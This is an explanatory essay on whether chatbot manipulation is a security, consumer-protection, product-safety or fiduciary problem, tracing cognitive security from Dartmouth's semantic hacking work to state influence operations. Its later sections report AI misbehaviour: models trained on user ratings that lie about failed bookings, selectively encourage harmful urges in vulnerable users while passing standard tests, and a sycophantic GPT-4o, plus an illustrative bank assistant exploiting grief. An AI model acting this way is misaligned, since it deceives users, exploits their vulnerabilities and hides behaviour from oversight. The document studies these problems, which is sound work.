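# Treating AI Manipulation as a Security Problem or a Consumer Protection Problem

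## What manipulation by a chatbot is, and four ways to treat it

A chatbot manipulates someone when it uses conversation to influence them by bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. Chatbots, or "conversational systems", include general assistants such as ChatGPT, companion apps that play the part of a friend or partner, and agents that help people shop or give them advice. They can change what people believe, buy and do. Legislators, regulators, courts and AI companies all have some power to respond to manipulation, but they disagree about what kind of problem it is.

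Two documents show the disagreement. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, voted to study companion chatbots. Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, supported the study and wrote that chatbots are "products like any other", whose suppliers must obey consumer protection law. Yin and Heng, in *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, wrote for a Stanford task force that a security framing "best accounts for the emerging dangers". Neither document is government policy, since Meador wrote as one commissioner and the task force began as a group of students and researchers. Still, a legislator would fund a consumer agency on Meador's view and a defence against attacks on the task force's.

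Meador did not quite keep to his position that a chatbot is a product like any other. He opened with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025 and whose suicidal thinking allegedly developed over long conversations with ChatGPT. He cited press reports of chatbots holding sexual conversations with minors. He wrote that familiar internet platforms present known risks and give parents controls, whereas chatbots that endorse sexual exploitation and physical harm pose "a threat of a wholly new order". He also quoted the White House's AI Action Plan, which concedes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output.

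### Manipulation and its neighbours

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, use the example of a car dealership to distinguish rational persuasion, coercion and deception. A manager wants her sales team to work late. If she argues that summer shoppers stay out longer, so working evenings will earn the team more commission, she is using rational persuasion, because she gives the staff reasons they can weigh and reject. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she coerces them, because she leaves them no acceptable alternative and they know what is happening to them. If she makes that threat without the authority to sack anyone, she deceives them, because she makes them believe something false.

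Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator steers someone's decision without that person's awareness, or by defeating assumptions people can usually rely on. Their test case is a martini lover who ought not to drink. Friends who parade fine martinis in front of her are tempting her openly, and the choice stays hers. Other friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, without telling her why. She had planned an evening of drinking, though she agreed that she ought not to, and the articles lead her to decide against it. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation even though nobody has told her anything false, so on their view manipulation requires neither a lie nor a bad outcome.

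In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) instead counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He doubts that hiddenness can define manipulation, because it is hard to say what has to be disclosed. Must a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, since everyone understands why the pictures are there. If smokers learned that the alcohol lobby had paid for the pictures to move people from smoking to drinking, they would rightly feel manipulated. For conversational systems, their reply is more useful than the definition it defends, because it leads investigators to ask what users reasonably assume about why they are getting a particular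 answer, and whether that assumption is correct.

The hidden-influence view leaves out open pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points to nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most people call manipulative and which nobody could fail to notice. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who gives in to an open guilt trip has either been coerced or acted on a bad reason. This is a serious limitation for chatbots, because a companion app that openly pleads with a lonely user not to log off would not count as manipulative. Sunstein's test covers the pleading app, but it relies on the word "sufficiently", which his critics fairly describe as a value judgement. A definition broad enough for practical use has to include both hidden influence and open pressure on a person's vulnerabilities, and it will leave borderline cases.

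Intent is a further difficulty in defining manipulation, and a greater one for machines than for people. The working definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), requires that the influence circumvent reasoning "deliberately". Under the "indifference view", set out in Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, a design can serve a manipulative function even if no individual or group intended the result. The test is whether the influence aims to show people reasons at all. If a company trains a system to keep people talking and never checks how it does so, its conduct would meet this test but fall outside DeepMind's definition. Since the legal routes differ over whether anyone must have meant harm, it is better to leave intent out of the definition and add it only where the law requires it.

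### A conversation in which everything is true

Suppose a 61-year-old man asks his bank's chat assistant whether to move his savings into an annuity, which takes a lump sum and pays a fixed income for life. Some weeks earlier, he told it that his brother had died and that he was sleeping badly. "It would pay you the same amount every month for as long as you live," the assistant replies. "You told me you lie awake worrying about money." When he asks about drawbacks, it answers, "There is a charge if you take the money out in the first seven years," then adds, "You said your brother always meant to sort out his finances and never got round to it." He asks whether he can think it over. The assistant replies, "Of course. The current rate ends on Friday," and he signs on Thursday.

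Every statement is true, and the assistant disclosed the main drawback when he asked. But the remark about his brother gives him no reason to prefer an annuity to a savings account. It appeals to his grief, and it works partly because he does not know why the assistant brought it up. The bank had set the assistant to sell annuities, and reminding him of his brother was the most likely way to close the sale. The Friday deadline is harder to judge, because an honest adviser would mention it too. Many real disputes will involve replies like that one, which inform the customer and pressure him at the same time.

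The annuity may even suit him. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage to a person's reasoning that all manipulation involves, from outcome harm, which arises only if the person changes a belief or behaviour in a way that harms them. The man has suffered process harm whatever happens to his money. The same team tested something close to this arrangement in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In one condition, they gave the model a covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. A model may deceive despite that instruction, but the researchers considered influence without falsehood worth measuring separately.

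### What conversation adds

Advertisers and platforms had strong tools before chatbots. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Sunstein recounts in *Manipulation* that people who saw fewer positive posts went on to write fewer themselves. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "worthless", stressed or like a failure; Facebook called the report misleading. Companies working this way had to infer moods from traces of behaviour and then choose among messages that other people had already written.

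People say how they feel in conversation, and a chatbot with a memory can keep what they said. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman in a café with an old friend, a chatbot that reassured her when she lost her job and reminds her of her worth. For a while its memory faltered and its conversation became shallow, until a repair fixed the problem. Her history with the chatbot is real to her, but it is stored on the servers of a company that can remove it or make use of it through an update.

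Unlike a billboard, a conversational system can also adjust at every turn, answering an objection or dropping a line that failed and trying another. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour over several turns, includes among its fifteen strategies "doubling down", where the system refuses to concede after the user has pointed out an error. Another strategy uses exaggerated praise and false empathy to build trust and advance a preset goal. This is a deliberate use of sycophancy, the tendency of many systems to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) traces the risk to systems that infer a great deal about people, echo their biases back to them and seldom say no, and it acknowledges that the resulting manipulation may be unintentional.

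A chatbot can also reach more people than a pushy salesman, who affects only his own customers. The company that develops a conversational system, or offers it under its own name, is its provider, and one change a provider makes to a model can alter its conversations with everyone who uses it. A business that uses a provider's system to serve or reach others, as the bank does, is a deployer, and can add instructions that its customers never see. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney worries about manipulation on an unprecedented scale and argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another.

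It is less certain how much persuasive power these features add than that they exist. Akbulut and colleagues report conflicting results on tailoring a message to its reader. One group found in 2024 that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile persuaded markedly better, while another found in 2025 that personalisation had only small effects and that the density of facts in a reply mattered more. A reply that persuades with many accurate facts may be good argument rather than manipulation.

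### Four framings

A framing is a view of what kind of problem something is, and it determines who is responsible for the problem and which tools apply. People frame manipulation by chatbots in four ways.

Cognitive security is the protection of people's perception, reasoning and judgement against hostile or hazardous influence. Those who adopt this approach have an adversary in mind, typically a foreign state or an organised group that uses conversational systems to shape what a population believes. The victim is a public or an electorate more than any one person. Security agencies and the providers' own threat teams find the operation, trace it to someone, and close accounts, issue warnings or impose sanctions. They do not usually arrange compensation for the people who were manipulated. The approach suits covert campaigns but does little for the man with the annuity, whose bank operates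 openly.

In consumer protection, the wrongdoer is a business that misleads its customers or harms them unfairly, perhaps through a dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. In the United States, the FTC and state attorneys general bring the cases, and they usually seek an order to stop, refunds and sometimes a penalty. Sunstein observes that US law polices deception readily but manipulation rarely, because manipulation takes so many forms and is hard to regulate as such in a country committed to free markets and free expression. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) suggests that lawmakers begin by banning the most egregious practices, since a general legal right would risk being vague and too broad. In a case against the bank, an agency that could not point to a false statement would probably have to argue unfairness.

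Treating the chatbot as a defective product shifts attention from the sales pitch to the design. An injured user or a bereaved family sues the provider for building something unreasonably dangerous, or for failing to warn of dangers it knew or should have known about. A court decides, and the usual remedy is damages, though regulators can also set safety requirements before release. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death is broadly of this kind. Voinea, Register and colleagues note that, unlike with many other products, a chatbot's persuasive power comes from the product itself, through language. That helps a claimant trace the harm to the design, but it also means that the alleged defect consists of words, and courts have far more experience with physical defects such as faulty brakes.

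The last framing treats manipulation as a breach of trust. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, trustee or investment adviser, owes a duty of loyalty, which is a legal duty to put another person's interests ahead of its own. The wrongdoer is an adviser who served itself, and the victim is whoever relied on it. Courts can undo the transaction or make the adviser hand over its profit, in some cases even if the client lost nothing, so this framing can cover process harm that the others would miss. Sunstein mentions that undue influence, a doctrine in contract law, raises related concerns. The obstacle is that the man with the annuity would first have to show that his bank's assistant, or the company behind it, owed him a duty of loyalty.

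| Framing | Typical wrongdoer | Victim | Who acts | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive security | Foreign state or organised group | A public or electorate | Security agencies, providers' threat teams | Exposure, closed accounts, sanctions |
| Consumer protection | Business that misleads or unfairly harms | Customers | FTC, state attorneys general | Orders to stop, refunds, penalties |
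| Product safety | Provider of a defective system | Injured user or family | Courts, safety regulators | Damages, design changes |
| Fiduciary duty | Adviser who breaks trust | The person who relied on it | Courts, professional regulators | Undone transactions, surrendered profits |

### Why the choice matters

The choice of framing determines whom an investigator suspects. A security analyst who reads the annuity transcript will look for an outsider who tampered with the assistant, find none, and close the case. A consumer lawyer will ask what the bank told the assistant to do. A product liability lawyer will ask why the provider's system exploits bereavement when someone tells it to sell. A lawyer concerned with loyalty will ask what the customer believed the assistant was for. None of them has misread the transcript, but if none of them takes the case, the customer bears the loss.

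A government can use several framings at once, and often it should, but they give the provider incompatible roles. Under the security framing, the provider is an ally that watches its own system for attackers and shares what it finds, but under the other three it is a likely defendant. Yin and Heng leave open which institutions, if any, should be responsible for cognitive security, and for now providers hold much of the evidence. An agency that depends on a company's voluntary reports may hesitate to sue that company over what they contain, and a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to report less.

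## How cognitive security grew out of information-operations work

The security framing is about thirty years older than the dispute over chatbots, and at first it concerned machines as much as people's minds. After the Cold War, American defence planners began to treat information as something to fight over. In *Information Warfare*, Rothrock suggested that historians might date the military's adoption of the idea to 1993 and 1994, and he was already asking for "some constructive skepticism" about it.

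Martin Libicki, an analyst at the National Defense University, supplied the vocabulary in *The Mesh and the Net* (1994), which sorted attacks on computer networks into physical, syntactic and semantic. A physical attack damages hardware, and a syntactic attack, such as a virus, disrupts the way a system works. A semantic attack leaves the machine running but supplies misinformation, so that a person or program relying on the machine makes a wrong decision. In *Cognitive Hacking* (2003), Cybenko, Giani and Thompson read Libicki as describing false information slipped into exchanges between software agents. They contrasted this with the view of the security writer Bruce Schneier, for whom the target was the way people give meaning to what they read. Libicki did not think the danger was pressing, and in *What Is Information Warfare?* (1995) he put semantic attacks in a category of warfare that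 he considered largely fictional.

### Cognitive hacking at Dartmouth

From 2001 to 2003, George Cybenko led the Semantic Hacking Project at Dartmouth College, funded by the US Departments of Defense and Justice. The standard account of computer security, from 1981, listed three threats: someone discloses, changes or withholds information without authority. Cybenko and his colleagues saw that many harms fitted none of these. For example, a fraudster who lies on a message board has as much right to use the board as anyone else. The researchers used the term "cognitive hacking" for attacks that succeed only if they change what users perceive and then what they do.

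Cybenko and colleagues treated fraud and propaganda as security problems by counting users as part of the system. Anyone who misled the users had then damaged the system, even without breaking into a computer. The whole security framing depends on including users, but doing so made it hard to define cognitive hacking. Cybenko and colleagues wanted the term to cover false posts that push up a share price but not advertising, and they admitted that the line between the two was hard to draw.

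Thompson and Guillory (2025), in *The history of the semantic hacking project*, list seven countermeasures that the team proposed. Three are for people who have only one source to go on:

- **Authentication and trust ratings.** The user checks that the source is genuine and keeps a record of how often it has been right.
- **Trajectory modelling.** Software predicts how a stream of information should develop and raises an alarm when it departs from the prediction, as when a weather station reports a temperature far outside its history.
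- **Ulam games.** The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie. Without lies it takes twenty, because each answer halves the field and 2^20 is just over a million. If the person may lie *k* times, asking each question 2*k* + 1 times and taking the majority answer will work, so a single lie raises the count to sixty. Mathematicians have looked for cheaper methods.

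The other four compare several sources:

- **Collaborative filtering.** Users rate sources, much as shoppers rate sellers.
- **Byzantine generals models.** These come from distributed computing, and they let the honest members of a group reach agreement although other members send false messages.
- **Collusion detection.** Software looks for accounts that agree too closely, as a detective might distrust witnesses who all give the same height and weight.
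- **Linguistic analysis.** Similarities of style can show that one author is writing under many names.

The team built a working prototype of only one of the seven. All seven test whether a source is genuine, accurate or independent, and the bank's assistant in the annuity conversation would probably have passed. Ulam's method suits dialogue better than the others, but it is designed to detect lies, and the assistant didn't tell any.

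Thompson, who worked on the original project, now credits it with the insight that an attacker can steer how people interpret information without falsifying anything. The 2003 chapter only partly supports this, because it describes cognitive attacks as working through misinformation, by which it means false or misleading information. Its discussion of law comes close to the modern problem. Cybenko and colleagues warned that people would probably believe a humanlike software agent more readily than a human, even though no conscience would stop the agent from saying whatever its programmers wanted. They thought the law might need new doctrines for techniques that seemed to bypass critical thinking.

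### A founding example that was a securities case

The first example in the Dartmouth chapter is a stock fraud. In November 1999 three young men in southern California bought almost all the shares of NEI Webworld, a bankrupt Dallas printing company with no assets, at 5 to 17 cents each. Over a weekend, using public computers in a university library, they posted more than 500 messages under many names. They claimed that a wireless company was about to buy NEI, and used some of the accounts to pose as outsiders discussing the news. The shares had closed at 13 cents on Friday, but on Monday they opened at $8 and passed $15 within an hour. The men sold their shares for a profit of about $364,000, and by 10:14 that morning the price had fallen to 25 cents.

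The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that protects investors, took up the case. The SEC (1999) announced that it had identified the men "within a matter of days" despite their great efforts to hide. *Arash Aziz-Golshani, Hootan Melamed & Allen Derzakharian* (1999) describes a civil action under the antifraud provisions of the securities laws and a freeze on the defendants' assets. FBI agents arrested two of the men. Both pleaded guilty, and *Arash Aziz-Golshani et al. and Arash Molayem* (2001) reports that they received sentences of 15 and 10 months. *Arash Aziz-Golshani et al* (2003) reports that by the end of the last civil claim, the court had ordered about $1 million in surrendered profits and penalties, including for the manipulation of other stocks. The criminal court had also ordered one defendant to pay $566,433 in restitution.

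A founding example of the security framing was therefore entirely an investor-protection case. The SEC didn't need the idea of a cognitive attack, because it had false statements about a stock and soon had the names of the people who posted them. NEI was not unusual among the project's examples. Cybenko and colleagues classed seven of their seventeen cases as fraud and attributed none of the seventeen to a foreign government. In one of the fraud cases, the FTC pursued a man who had registered misspelt web addresses to trap visitors in advertisements.

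Investor protection also had weak points. Jonathan Lebed, aged 15, made about $800,000 in six months by buying shares and then praising them online under several names. The sample message in the chapter is mostly breathless predictions. The SEC let him keep part of the money, which the Dartmouth team took as a sign that his legal guilt was unclear. Legal action was also slow, and the SEC sued the NEI defendants a month after the crash, when the buyers had already lost money.

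Cybenko and his colleagues wanted tools for the interval between someone posting misinformation and a victim acting on it. This was a sensible division of work, since ordinary computer security covers the time before and legal remedies begin after. Thompson and Guillory believe that trust ratings, trajectory modelling and linguistic analysis might have exposed the NEI scheme during that interval. They may be right about trust ratings and linguistic analysis, but trajectory modelling based on the share price would not have raised an alarm until Monday morning, and investors had been placing orders since Saturday.

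*Cybenko web full of false info* (2002), an article in the college newspaper The Dartmouth, reported that investigators traced many cognitive hacks because the schemes were so large. A chatbot that manipulates customers one at a time, in private, may never produce a spike that anyone notices.

### From fraud to foreign states

By 2017, the people using this vocabulary worried mainly about Russia. On 27 April that year, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on information operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shape what a target audience believes or does. One witness was Rand Waltzman of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Thompson and Guillory credit his testimony with popularising the term "cognitive security" in national security circles.

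Waltzman's best example, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Cyber Enabled Information Operations* (2019), was a "cognitive denial of service". In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, someone floods a server with empty messages until it fails. In December 2011 opponents of the Russian government planned a demonstration and shared instructions on Twitter under the hashtag Triumfalnaya, the name of the square where they meant to gather. Supporters of the government posted automated rubbish under the same hashtag at ten tweets a second. Twitter kept working, and the company did not intervene because the flood broke none of its rules. But the demonstrators could no longer pick out the instructions, and their operation collapsed.

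This example supports a separate security framing much better than NEI Webworld does. The flood used up people's attention, but it sold nothing and didn't depend on false statements, so a consumer agency would have struggled to identify a business that had misled a customer.

Waltzman made two proposals. The first was a non-profit centre for cognitive security, outside government, that would do research, train people and distribute technology. In his written statement he added a team to identify influence campaigns and send out warnings. He wanted the US government to fund the centre for its first five years, but acknowledged that this might make it look like an instrument of the government. The second was a study, perhaps by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, of which laws and policies made operations in the "information environment" difficult, how to update them, and what organisation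 cognitive security required. These laws and policies were partly obstacles to American operations. From early on, the people who wanted to defend the public against manipulation also wanted their own side to be better at influence.

He also distinguished the new field from computer security, where a deceiver typically fools a few individuals to get into a machine. In cognitive security, he said, attackers targeted large public groups, and influencing them was itself the goal. At the same hearing, Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute doubted that technology was the place to begin. Watts said American monitoring tools had detected neither the rise of Islamic State nor Russia's interference in the 2016 election.

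NATO's Innovation Hub worked on a related idea, "cognitive warfare", and Thompson and Guillory credit a 2021 article in *NATO Review* with spreading the term among allied militaries. According to Frank Hoffman's survey of the literature, *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Chinese military writers had been discussing a "cognitive domain" since 2002. Hoffman quotes an early definition of cognitive warfare by François du Cluzel, a French officer whose work NATO built on: "the art of using technologies to alter the cognition of human targets". Du Cluzel held that psychological warfare tries to change *what* people think, whereas cognitive warfare tries to change *how* they think, a distinction that later connected the concept to chatbots.

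### What changed with chatbots

The Cognitive Security Task Force at Stanford applied the idea to generative AI in 2026. Yin and Heng, who direct it, define cognitive security as protection against "unauthorized access to and hazardous influence over cognitive processes". They compare a mental state to a finished document, which shows what the writer ended up thinking, and a mental process to the document's version history, which shows how the writer got there. Leaflets and false news stories are meant to change mental states, but Yin and Heng argue that the newer operations interfere with mental processes.

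One consequence, in their view, is that victims may be unable to notice an attack, because noticing it would require the faculties it has compromised. This may be true of some people, but the argument is dangerous to rely on because it gives no weight to a victim's insistence that nothing is wrong. Their main experimental example is a study in which University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum for four months, posting more than 1,000 comments with invented life stories tailored to the people they answered. The accounts scored far better than nearly all human members on the forum's measure of persuasion, and nobody detected them. This is good evidence that AI can persuade people covertly, but the accounts lied about who they were, as the NEI fraudsters had, and the experiment measured changes in opinion rather than damage to reasoning.

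The channel has also changed. The NEI investors met strangers on a message board, and someone aimed a flood of messages at the Moscow demonstrators. Yin and Heng observe that people now voluntarily form close relationships with AI products and supply details that a system can use to profile them. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in 2017 that people could put electrodes in their brains, "or we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot".

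This makes the word "unauthorized" in their definition awkward. All three threats in the 1981 account of computer security required a lack of authority, and the Dartmouth team had to drop that condition. Yin and Heng bring it back, but someone who installs a companion app and confides in it has authorised the access, at least in the sense a provider's lawyer would use. For chatbots, the definition therefore depends almost entirely on its other half, "hazardous influence", and whether an influence is hazardous is much harder to establish than whether someone had a password.

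Yin and Heng chose the term "security" after considering "cognitive liberty" (roughly, a person's right to govern their own mind), "mental privacy" (the right to keep its contents from others) and "cognitive safety". They chose it because people can build cognitive technologies with malicious intent, adapt them for hazardous influence, or use them in pursuit of "misaligned goals". Only the first plainly requires an adversary, so their framing can also cover a provider whose product harms its own users. They also liked the engineering habits associated with security, such as continuing attention to design, vulnerability and repair. Rights establish what people are owed, but they don't specify what an engineer should inspect. Their last reason is that security can mean trust among people who care what happens to one another, an attractive idea, though few readers will understand the word that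 way.

The most practical result is a proposed catalogue of vulnerabilities. Software companies already use a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, that numbers each known flaw so that everyone can discuss and fix the same one. Yin and Heng want a similar inventory of features in cognitive technologies that people could abuse, so that developers can deal with them before release, when repairs are cheaper. They also propose metrics for attacks and defences.

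The analogy is useful up to a point. A software company usually agrees that a hole in its program is a fault, but the bank's assistant relied on its memory of the customer, which is one of the features that make an assistant useful. An entry in the catalogue would have to describe a combination, such as a system that recalls a bereavement while it is trying to make a sale. Providers would dispute many such entries, partly because a published entry would make it harder to claim in court that they had not known of the danger.

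### Vague, old or useful

The military side of the field still has no agreed definition of cognitive warfare. In the 2026 defence authorisation act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to define the term. Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, call it "inconsistently defined" and offer their own definition. *Characterising Cyber Cognitive Attacks*, in the *RUSI Journal*, reviews 100 references and proposes another. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) extends the subject to drugs, electromagnetic stimulation of the brain and directed-energy weapons. *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, in 360isr, gives a definition that draws on NATO's and includes activities that affect the attitudes of "friendly" audiences, which could cover a government's recruitment campaign. A regulator could not enforce a rule based on a term defined this broadly and inconsistently.

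Matt Armstrong, who writes on the history of public diplomacy, thinks the term "cognitive warfare" adds nothing. In *"Cognitive Warfare" fails the cognitive test*, written as mountainrunner, he argues that it describes what Americans once called political warfare, which the diplomat George Kennan defined in 1948 as the use of every national means short of war. He doesn't think new technology justifies a new name. In 1898 the president of Harvard was already warning that the telegraph, the telephone and twice-daily newspapers had made the American population more "inflammable". Armstrong's stronger objection is to Hoffman's first definition of cognitive war, as seeking an advantage in the cognitive domain *or* some political or military result. Armstrong asks why anyone would seek the advantage except to achieve such a result.

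Hoffman moderately defends the term "cognitive warfare". He prefers "cognitive" to "information" or "influence" because it names the target and the intended effect, but he is less fond of "warfare". He also doubts that du Cluzel's distinction between what and how people think is valid or very useful. His doubt matters for the Stanford definition, which depends on a very similar distinction. A chatbot may bypass someone's reasoning during a single decision, as the bank's assistant did, or it may leave the person reasoning worse afterwards. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first does not establish it.

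Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer, objects on different grounds. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?*, he argues that each new label lets the military avoid asking why the previous effort failed. Nobody could prove that information operations worked, and Congress cut their budget by 74 per cent between 2009 and 2015. In a February 2002 poll, 74 per cent of Americans disapproved of government disinformation, a larger share than the 53 per cent who opposed torturing suspected terrorists in another poll at about that time. Rushing and colleagues hope to do better by measuring whether an attack makes an opponent decide more slowly or make more mistakes. Livieratos thinks these measures are better than counting likes, but that it is effectively impossible in a real war to tell what caused a commander's delay.

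The best reply comes from Jeremiah Lumbaca, a retired Green Beret who teaches irregular warfare and still believes in the idea of cognitive warfare, though he has changed his mind about part of it. He wrote *What Teaching Cognitive Warfare Taught Me About Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) after officers questioned him about his earlier work. He grants that cognitive warfare in its general sense is centuries old but argues that two things are new. An AI system can produce thousands of messages at once, each tailored to one person, and long exposure to such messages may change how people weigh evidence as well as what they conclude. He concedes that nobody has tested either claim in the field, and that even a successful attack could backfire because an overloaded commander might freeze, delegate or escalate.

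Lumbaca still thinks the defensive case is sound, because it requires accepting only that adversaries are shaping the information soldiers see. People worried about chatbots can make a similar argument for taking precautions without first proving lasting damage to reasoning. But Lumbaca's precautions are warning people about manipulative techniques before they encounter them, training them to recognise bias, and building good habits into a unit's routine. These are harder to apply to companion apps, because nobody can order users to attend training as an army can order soldiers, and the company that sells the app is also the organisation best placed to train them.

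## Working out who is manipulating whom

Before choosing a framing, a regulator or safety team needs a threat model, which is a statement of who might harm whom, how and why. They can build most of it by asking four questions in order. Who gains from the influence? Who controls how the system behaves? Did anyone intend the effect? Does the victim use the system, or only encounter its output?

In the annuity case, the bank gains a sale and writes the assistant's instructions, while the provider controls the underlying model. The bank intended to sell, though perhaps nobody there intended the remark about the dead brother. The victim is the customer using the assistant. If an insurer had instead planted praise of annuities on web pages that the assistant reads, the customer would have seen much the same conversation, but the bank might not have expected it either.

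The answers sort most cases into five types.

| Type | Who gains | Who controls the behaviour | Did anyone intend the effect? | The victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside operation | A state, a party or a paying client | The operator, through an ordinary account | Yes | Meets the output |
| Commercial design | The provider or deployer | The same business | It intended the engagement or sale, perhaps not the means | Uses the system |
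| Training side effect | The provider, if anyone | The provider, imperfectly | No | Uses the system |
| Third-party steering | An advertiser or propagandist | The provider, working with the outsider's material | The outsider did | Uses the system |
| Personal misuse | One user | That user, within the provider's limits | Yes | Meets the output |

### Outside operations

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to two covert campaigns, which its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark" (Russian) and "Bogus Bylines" (Iranian). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians ran a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but local employees produced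 much of the centre's published research themselves, apparently without knowing whom they worked for.

OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) notes that they were the first it had reported as high-impact. Most operations reach far fewer people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a bogus think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose social media posts typically got few views. The operators had copied 34 of the 36 website articles that investigators checked. One article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", evidently because someone had machine-translated a Slavic text. *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname.

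The operator may be a private company rather than a state. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency used Claude, Anthropic's model, to rewrite real news stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have read them. Anthropic suspected that clients with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda were paying, but could not confirm who they were. So even a successful investigation only partly answered the first question, who gains.

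These reports contain more information about how operations produce material than about whether it persuades people. Anthropic notes that it sits upstream of social media platforms and often stops an operation before it reaches an audience. Both companies grade operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads. A high grade shows that many people probably saw the material, but not that it changed their minds.

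### Commercial design

The suspected manipulator here is the business that offers the system. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually frank account of how it built the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes how the team optimised the models "directly for product engagement metrics". Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the team trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Other models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, or give it a thumbs-up. The team used these predictions to choose replies for further training, released the new model and repeated the process.

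In week-long trials on randomly chosen groups of users, seven of eight new models increased engagement, with its measured depth rising by up to 19.4 per cent. This establishes who gained, who controlled the behaviour and what they intended, but not that the models manipulated users. People also talk longer to a character that is more enjoyable to talk to, and the later models were much better at following the instructions that define a character. An investigator would need to know how the model kept people talking. Companion apps that respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty are a clearer case of manipulation.

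A deployer with a sales target, such as the bank, belongs here too.

### Training side effects

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it. On 2 May the company reported that the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. One change had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had helped weaken the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with users, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

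This could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting a model that flatters users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced worse behaviour in the laboratory. They repeatedly let a small model with ordinary safety training talk to simulated users who rated its replies, then retrained it on the ratings. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

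In another task, simulated users sought a chatbot therapist's support for harmful urges, such as taking drugs. The researchers made 2 per cent of these users gullible or over-dependent, and gave the model background on each user that hinted at whether they were. The model learned to encourage the urges of that 2 per cent while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

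Attempts to fix the problem sometimes hid it. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began steering people away from booking. The users in these experiments were simulated, which is an obvious weakness. Williams and colleagues reply that the same result would occur if only a small minority of real people rewarded bad advice, which is easy to believe after what happened with GPT-4o.

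In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated users, varying the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model had no information about which users wanted this. They tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are at fault, treating the forum's verdicts as the correct answers. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model's rate of wrongly judging at-fault posters not at fault rose by 3 to 4 percentage points.

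A model could do this because it has lost the ability to tell who is at fault, or because it has become lenient. Signal-detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of blameless posters the model clears, *F* the share of at-fault posters it clears, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

- discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and
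- the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], with a lower value meaning a readier "you're fine".

Before training, *H* was 0.61 and *F* was 0.34. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50 per cent lowered *c* by 0.46 and raised *d′* slightly, by 0.12. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not, but it had become more lenient with everybody. Asking for honesty hardly helped. False reassurance rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request.

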